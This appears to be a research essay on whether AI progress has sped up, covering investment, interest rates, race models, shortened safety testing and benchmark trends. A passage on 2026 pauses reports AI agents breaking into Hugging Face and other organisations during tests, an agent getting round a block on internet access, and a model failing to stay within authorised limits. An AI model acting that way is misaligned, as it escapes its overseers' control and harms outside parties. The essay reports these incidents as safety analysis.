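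Investment drives AI progress only after a delay, so anyone explaining a 2026 jump in capability should look at the chips that developers ordered in 2024 and 2025. The four technology companies spent far less then. In the third quarter of 2026, they spent as much as they had in about ten months of 2024. If this newer money goes into research, much of its effect is still to come.

Future spending depends increasingly on investors' mood. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They can pay for further growth by borrowing or selling shares, but higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, and lower share prices make selling shares less attractive.

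### Railways, fibre and earlier AI booms

Investors have often overspent on technologies that worked. In the 1840s, the British put huge sums into railway companies. Share prices peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850, but construction didn't peak until 1847 because companies were still building lines planned during the boom. The country gained a railway network, though many shareholders lost their savings. For at least two years, falling share prices did not mean that railway building had stopped.

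During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, encouraged partly by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about 12-fold a year. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was actually doubling only about once a year. Traffic kept growing even as the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

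Earlier AI booms ended because the promised capabilities did not arrive. The British government cut funding for AI research after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, and specialised computers to run them. These systems were useful for narrow problems but expensive to maintain and poor at unfamiliar cases. The market for the specialised computers collapsed in 1987, and funding for AI shrank again.

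Today's AI companies earn far more from their products than those of the 1980s did, so the current boom is more like those in railways or fibre than the one in expert systems. But neither precedent links a surge of investment to faster technical progress. Investment in fibre surged while internet traffic grew at a steady pace, and investment in expert systems surged as they approached their limits.

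The consultancy Gartner turned the pattern of boom and disappointment into a general model, the hype cycle. In this model, expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people learn what it is good for. Many technologies don't follow this path. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved through the cycle roughly as predicted. About 50 appeared on the charts for only one year. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

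The cycle also describes expectations rather than capability, so people can be disappointed with a technology that is improving quickly if they expected even more. Gartner put generative AI, which includes chatbots, at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025, the same year Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold.

### What interest rates would show

Share prices reflect the prospects of particular companies. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after inflation. They argued that these rates would rise if markets expected transformative AI, which would either make the economy grow many times faster or wipe out humanity. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates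 rise. A standard economic model puts this as

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and θ measures how strongly they want to spread consumption evenly over time. With impatience of 1 per cent, θ equal to 1, expected growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 per cent. If people expected growth to average 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent. If they expected 2 per cent growth but a 5 per cent risk of extinction each year, the rate would be 8 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also showed that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. Because long-term real rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

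By 1 December 2026, the interest rate on ten-year American government debt had risen to 5.05 per cent, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). If investors expected inflation of 2.5 per cent, the real rate was about 2.5 per cent, which fits ordinary growth in the example above. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributes that day's rise to strong economic reports and higher oil prices. Investors may demand a higher rate when they expect oil prices to raise inflation, even if their view of AI hasn't changed.

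Critics gave several reasons why real rates might stay low even if transformative AI were near. Most investors may not have thought about it. Those who have could bet on rising rates, but they might have to hold a losing position for years, and winning would be worthless to them if AI killed everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied that such investors could profit as soon as others came to share their view. Another objection is that people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down even while the economy as a whole gets richer.

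Some evidence suggests that rates react to AI in the opposite direction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the model above, this would mean the releases made investors expect less growth or less risk of extreme outcomes. But the study covered few releases, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

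Interest rates are also slow to signal dangerous acceleration. Suppose investors expect nine years of 2 per cent growth and a single year of 20 per cent. Average growth over the decade is then 3.8 per cent, and in the example above the ten-year real rate rises by only 1.8 points, which ordinary economic news can also cause. Capabilities could also advance faster than safeguards inside AI companies long before they change economy-wide growth. Low real rates are therefore better evidence against expectations of explosive economic growth than against a dangerous speed-up in AI research.

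### How much a surge should change an estimate

A surge in hype and investment can accompany either a real acceleration in AI progress or a mere boom, a period of enthusiasm in which progress does not speed up. An observer can use probability theory to weigh this evidence. Suppose the observer starts with a 20 per cent chance that progress is accelerating, and that a surge accompanies 90 per cent of real accelerations and 60 per cent of mere booms. These numbers are invented, but the railway, fibre and expert-system booms are reasons not to set the figure for mere booms low.

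Out of 100 such periods, 20 are real accelerations, and 18 of those come with a surge. The other 80 are mere booms, and 48 of those come with a surge as well. An observer who sees a surge is therefore in one of 66 periods, of which 18 are real accelerations:

chance of acceleration given a surge = 18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27 per cent

The surge raises the estimate by only seven points because its likelihood ratio is just 1.5 (90 divided by 60). A sign that appeared in 90 per cent of accelerations but only 10 per cent of booms would have a ratio of 9 and raise the estimate to 69 per cent. With the original numbers, the absence of a surge would be more informative than its presence. Only 2 of the 34 periods without one are real accelerations, so the estimate would fall to about 6 per cent.

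Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 20 to 46 per cent. But capital spending, valuations and cloud revenue partly reflect the same money and the same hopes, so together they may be worth little more than one sign. Another magazine cover or funding round adds hardly anything. A different kind of evidence, such as a measured change in how fast capabilities improve, can add much more.

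### When prices and capabilities part

Share prices are an unreliable measure of AI progress because an advance can make them fall. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported a cost of less than $6 million for the final training run of R1's base model, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Its shares reached new records within months.

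The drop in AI stocks in November 2026 also had little to do with the models' capabilities. On 5 November the Nasdaq lost 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) links the fall to rising interest rates, debt and the prospect of tighter rules on data centres after the midterm elections. The chipmaker AMD lost more than a tenth of its value that day, although it had just reported more than doubling its data-centre sales. Later in the month, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and worries about circular financing pushed prices down further. By 1 December Nvidia's shares had partly recovered but were still about 34 per cent below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

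Claims of new capabilities continued during the sell-off. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that OpenAI had released new models. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, briefly fell below their sale price of $83 the following week, and closed at almost $111 on 1 December. That rebound of about a third within days is unlikely to reflect an equal rise in the value of its models.

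The fall could still slow AI progress later. In October the technology companies were planning to spend even more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought the four largest would probably spend a trillion dollars in total. If more expensive borrowing and new limits on data centres force them to build less, researchers will have fewer chips for the models of 2028 and 2029.

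## What shows that competitors are giving up safety for speed?

AI companies are racing when one releases a model earlier, or tests it for less time, in response to a rival. They can also spend heavily and move fast for other reasons. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hurried only because customers were waiting, each would work at the same speed without the other two. The difference matters to anyone who wants to slow AI development, because an agreement between rivals can slow a race but does little about companies that hurry for reasons of their own.

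### Richardson's equation

The best-known description of such a response comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equation for one of two hostile countries as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's own level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x rises. The reaction term, ky, grows with the rival's arms. The fatigue term, ax, is the burden of the arms the country already has, which slows further buildup. Richardson called the constant g grievance. For an AI company, g could be the ambition to build better models regardless of what anyone else does. The rival follows an equation of the same form. If both countries have the same coefficients, their arms settle at a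 stable level when fatigue is stronger than reaction (a > k) and grow without limit when reaction is stronger (k > a).

A company that reacts strongly to its rival can look the same from outside as one driven by its own ambition. Suppose two companies are both at level 10, where fatigue reduces each one's growth by 1 unit a year. If they react to each other with k = 0.5 and have no ambition of their own, each grows at 5 − 1 = 4 units a year. If they ignore each other and have an ambition of 5, each also grows at 4 units a year. Watching for longer distinguishes the two cases if ambition stays constant, because the reacting pair speeds up and the ambitious pair slows down. But ambition may grow with success, and a company that adds half of its own level every year follows exactly the same curve as one that adds half of an equally large rival's level.

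Richardson modeled an arms race as each side reacting to the other's weapons, and he took the exponential growth of military spending in Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for this model. Smith points out that arms industries and interest groups inside each country, or a third country that frightened both sides, could have produced the same growth without either alliance reacting to the other. Similarly, AI companies might all speed up at once because a chipmaker released a new product.

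To tell whether a company is reacting to a rival or following its own ambition, an observer needs a change in the rival's position that is unrelated to the company. If the rival in the example turns out to be at level 5 instead of 10, the reacting company slows from 4 units a year to 1.5, while the ambitious one stays at 4. In practice, the most useful evidence would be a company's release and testing plans from just before and just after a rival's surprise success or failure.

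Sometimes a competitor announces how it will react to its rivals, as Britain did before the First World War with its policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Without such announcements, reactions are hard to detect even in long records. Smith reports limited evidence that equations of Richardson's type describe military spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 are one of the better fits, but the relationship seems to have ended at about the time both became nuclear powers. The AI companies have been competing for only a few years, so announced policies and single episodes with clear timing are more promising evidence than statistics.

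### Racing to the precipice

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but later models assume that rivals weigh the danger against the prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

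A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e/μ. The cut also costs the team ε/n, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, and each of the n teams is equally likely to win. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

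s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. Extra teams lower this value. Each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while the gain from a cut stays the same.

More knowledge can also raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by dropping precautions. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's margin decides the outcome. A close second would cut its own safety to overtake, so the leader has to cut first, until the chase is no longer worth the risk to its rival. The leader's safety ends up at its margin divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. For the greatest enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

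| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for far more than carelessness. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

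Taken at face value, the model is an argument against public leaderboards and capability indexes, which tell every company how close its rivals are. But it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their version, two states compete and the chance of winning is

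chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, and 98 per cent if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little from cutting safety, and states that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge. Only in highly decisive races does the warning of Armstrong and colleagues hold. Competition between AI companies doesn't look very decisive so far, since followers catch up within months, but that could change if the first company to automate its research pulled away from the rest.

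In both models, the rivals choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety work advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety work has reached, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. The firms race if the overall risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops purely out of self-interest and waits for safety work to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes waiting harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. Transparency did harm in the 2013 model, but it helps here because a firm needs to know whether its rival has really stopped.

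Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which brought one step of progress, or unsafe development, which brought one and a half steps and more immediate reward. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players facing a 60 per cent maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 90 per cent, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

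The researchers also found that a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round, which is a small-scale example of a reaction term. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks too, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both patterns turned up after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI disaster would hurt careful companies too.

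### Less time for testing

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a company that moves money from safety to speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. This gives the others a reason to do the same, so the shift could spread through an industry. The most direct sign of it would be shorter testing.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but was allowing only days for the new o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called this "reckless".

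OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is a fair answer to concerns about the number of days spent testing, since a program can do in an afternoon what took testers weeks in 2022. It is a weaker answer to what the report found about misuse testing. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on dangerous material to see how much a determined person could get them to help with, for example, biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, which the company described as nearly identical to the final ones.

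The same report contains evidence for both of Richardson's explanations. Some sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But a tester quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* blamed demand, saying "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". If that tester was right, OpenAI would have hurried even without rivals. Only the company's own plans could settle this, for example by showing that it cut short a scheduled month of testing after a competitor's launch.

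Testing before release also misses the period when a company is already using a new model internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that in October 2026 Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two of the researchers who had warned of an intelligence explosion a few weeks earlier, said companies had often not deployed internal safeguards. This period would be easier to check if, as annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, developers sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version. They could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90. A fixed minimum would not show how good the tests were, but no company could shorten it to catch up with a competitor.

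### Faster releases and late paperwork

The time between releases is easy to observe but hard to interpret. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then released GPT-5.1 three months later and GPT-5.2 a month after that. But companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and OpenAI released several other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Frequent small releases may even be safer than rare large ones, because each one changes less. However, they leave less room for safety work if testing capacity doesn't grow to match. For example, a company that needs three months to test a model and releases one every month has three models in testing at any time.

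In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released its well-received Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days. The change of plan followed a rival's success, which comes close to showing that OpenAI was reacting to a competitor rather than pursuing its own ambitions. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that the company had worked on the model for months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI moved people and money in response to Google, but it isn't evidence that the company tested less.

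Developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card that describes its safety tests. In 2025 several of these cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that it had considered the first release experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. OpenAI published no separate card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. A late card may mean that the tests were unfinished at launch, or only that nobody had written them up. Either way, customers had the model before outsiders could judge the tests. Reports published on time can also have gaps. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" how much the company's progress had sped up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid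 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that companies react to their competitors is in their own safety policies. In April 2025, days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated framework. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception, and Google noted in its framework that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones.

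Such clauses resemble Britain's two-navies rule, because they announce a reaction in advance. They are also sensible in that one careful company's restrictions prevent little harm if a rival has already released a dangerous capability without protection. But they share the weakness of Davidson's speed limit. Each company judges its rivals for itself, and each exception can set off the next, while a developer that never made any promises may set off the first.

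In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new written policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its caution therefore depends on its rivals' position, which closely matches the public-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

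Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, and that a pledge it would not have kept protected nobody. This is a strong argument if rivals really would press ahead, but rivals also learn from an unconditional pledge what Anthropic will do. Under the conditions Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which firms may either race or wait, a credible promise to stop can make it safe for the other side to stop too. The policy change also doesn't determine how Anthropic behaves. Nine months later, it delayed its next leading model even though no pledge required it to.

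### Were the pauses of 2026 restraint?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access, and the company halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

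OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents these decisions as a policy of "pacing the development and release of our models". The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that staff find the gaps first. OpenAI says that the new requirements slow its releases. These measures also indicate which safeguards the company previously lacked. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on isolated environments alone, and it now monitors every internal use of a model with tools.

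After Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations is an ambiguous sign because it prevents further accidents but also means the company learns less about what its models can do.

Most of these pauses followed an accident, but a pause can both repair damage that speed caused and show restraint. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, self-interested firms race when they face little risk and wait when they face a lot, so an accident that raises managers' estimate of the risk could make a racing firm wait. A company would give stronger evidence of restraint if it slowed down before anything went wrong outside the company, gave up something valuable and stayed slow after fixing the immediate fault. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra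 meets the first two conditions, since OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned launch. The two-week pause is much weaker evidence, because models improve little in so short a time.

Slower releases need not mean slower progress. In September, Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down while METR was conducting the review that found his company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He may still have been sincere. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that, when risk is high, would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to give up first. A firm in that position could sincerely ask for a common slowdown and keep going until it gets one.

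Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon supported Amodei's appeal. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. The letter shows that many experts considered the pace a problem. It did not slow development by itself, because the tools did not exist yet and most computer scientists have no say over release dates. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

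The companies have also strengthened their safety tests, although much of the testing still happens in-house (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). OpenAI promised to let outside groups test its models during training, but Constantin found that it had named no partner and set no terms of access (*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). Both evaluators and companies also told NPR that current methods cannot ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

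Richardson's problem also arises when several companies slow down within a few months of each other. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's postponed training run in November could be reactions to each other, separate responses to separate accidents, or a shared response to public pressure. Observers can again tell which by watching what one company does when only the other changes course, for instance whether Anthropic would delay again if OpenAI returned to its old pace.

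### The danger of race talk

A competitor can react only to what it believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and some intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The following year, satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had very few such missiles, usually estimated at four, and that the United States had more.

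The discovery that the Soviets had fewer missiles than estimated was a test of whether the United States was reacting to them or pursuing its own ambitions. If fear of Soviet missiles had driven the American programme, the programme should have shrunk. Instead the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The arms industry, the air force and domestic politics evidently helped keep the programme going, though planners could also argue that they were preparing for what the Soviets might build next. By about 1970 the Soviets had built more long-range missiles than the Americans, so the race had become real even though it began with a false estimate.

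In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages governments and companies to cut corners on safety and makes rivals less willing to talk to each other. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the American claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. He found little public evidence that China's leaders were pursuing that goal in the way the claim implies, and he warned that acting on the claim could make it true.

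Game theory partly supports him. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, the same two firms may either race or wait, so a persuasive story about a reckless rival could be enough to make them race, which is the worse outcome. The story matters less when risk is low, because the firms then race anyway. Secrecy helps false stories survive. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

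Talk of a race also helps people who want to avoid regulation, because any rule then seems to help the other side, but such talk can still be accurate. Altman's memo, the exceptions in the safety policies and Anthropic's new condition for pausing all show companies watching each other closely. The evidence for rivalry among American companies is therefore much better than the evidence for a race between governments to build superintelligence. But rivalry among American companies doesn't imply that Chinese developers would speed up if American ones slowed down. They might slow down too, because some of them learn from American models and would have less to copy.

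## Have the measured capabilities of AI systems sped up?

Most public measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, and by late 2026 there was enough data to show that the faster pace had lasted. The evidence for another speed-up in 2026 is much weaker, because it comes from only a few models and the tests that could confirm it have become too easy for the best models.

### One line or two

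To test for a trend break, an analyst fits one straight line to a series of scores, then fits separate lines to the scores before and after a certain date, and compares the errors. Suppose the best scores on an index, taken every six months, are 100, 103, 107, 110, 117, 125, 132 and 140. A single line rises by 11.6 points a year, and its squared errors total about 46. Two lines, split after the fourth score, rise by 6.8 and 15.2 points a year, and their squared errors total only 0.4.

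Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, so a better fit is not enough to establish a break. A fairer test is whether they also predict new scores better, because a curve that only follows chance variation in the old data will predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves in this way on four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Some of the curves are straight lines and others keep getting steeper. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict the next six months of scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

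On every series except WeirdML, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well. A straight line implies a constant pace, while one of the other curves Epoch AI tried reaches infinity at a definite date. The data are therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than of how it will continue.

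A single line fitted the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't recently focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a break in the trend.

### How the choice of data moves the answer

Looking for a break date after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. By the usual standard, a test of one date has a 5 per cent chance of finding a break in a series that has none. Twenty independent tests would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Tests of neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test has to be. If only one coefficient can change and the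 analyst searches the middle 70 per cent of the series, the test statistic has to exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8. A search also tends to exaggerate the size of a break, because it picks the date at which chance makes the data before and after look most different.

An analyst can avoid searching for a split in the data by choosing one for an independent reason. Epoch AI did this when it divided models by type, although everyone already knew that reasoning models had done well. Data that arrive after the analysis give a better test.

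When a series contains only record-setting models, a burst of releases adds many points within a few months, which gives those months more weight in the fitted line. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with the best score on each day, which weights every day equally, and with only the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also left out single models, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a few unusual results determined which curve fit best. The speed-up appeared in every version, but Epoch AI calls the leave-out check approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal test.

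A new set of tasks can change the slope even if the models stay the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, which is more than one halving. If the horizon of a model released two years later stayed the same, a doubling time of four months would now appear to be 3.3 months.

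### The index since 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to April 2024. From then until December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. That was 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Newer scores show that the 2024 speed-up on this index was real and has lasted. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. That is a gain of almost 16 points a year. At the pace before the speed-up, the best score would have reached only about 159.

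It is less clear whether the index sped up again in 2026. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record and above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 the index rose by about 19 points a year, so adding two months and one model to the series raises the estimated pace from 16 points a year to 19. If the next few leading models also score above the earlier trend, the case for a second break will be much stronger.

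OpenAI tracks its progress on an internal version of the ECI. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods.

### Many doubling times

METR's time horizon also began to grow faster around 2024, but estimates of its pace vary widely. The table compares these estimates with a series from *WeirdML Time Horizons*. That series uses language models' estimates of how long people would need for WeirdML's problems, adjusted to the author's own estimates for three of them.

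| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| WeirdML | all models in the series | 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8) | 4.3-fold |

METR's estimates of the doubling time vary partly because some combine slow early years with fast later ones. The shortest estimate also relies on the fewest models. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January figures, estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months. It predicted a return to seven months by 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Two years at the faster pace would still make time horizons about ten times as long as they would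 have been under the old trend.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The correction hardly changes the trend. If a series had doubled every 89 days for two years, cutting only its last value by 20 per cent would raise the doubling time to about 93 days.

The uncertainty about individual models matters far more. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Its lower end is barely above the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimates are noisier for the newest models because it has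 few very long tasks. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, even though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

In early 2026, the horizon at 80 per cent success showed a much less sharp rise than the horizon at 50 per cent. Opus 4.5 had a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was almost 11 times the second, compared with four to six times for the systems in METR's original study. In METR's formula, a larger ratio means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Opus 4.6 reached about an hour at 80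 per cent, which commenters on *METR Time Horizons* said was on the existing trend.

METR could say only that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers estimates above that unreliable on that set of tasks. METR's 50 per cent horizon estimates therefore can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

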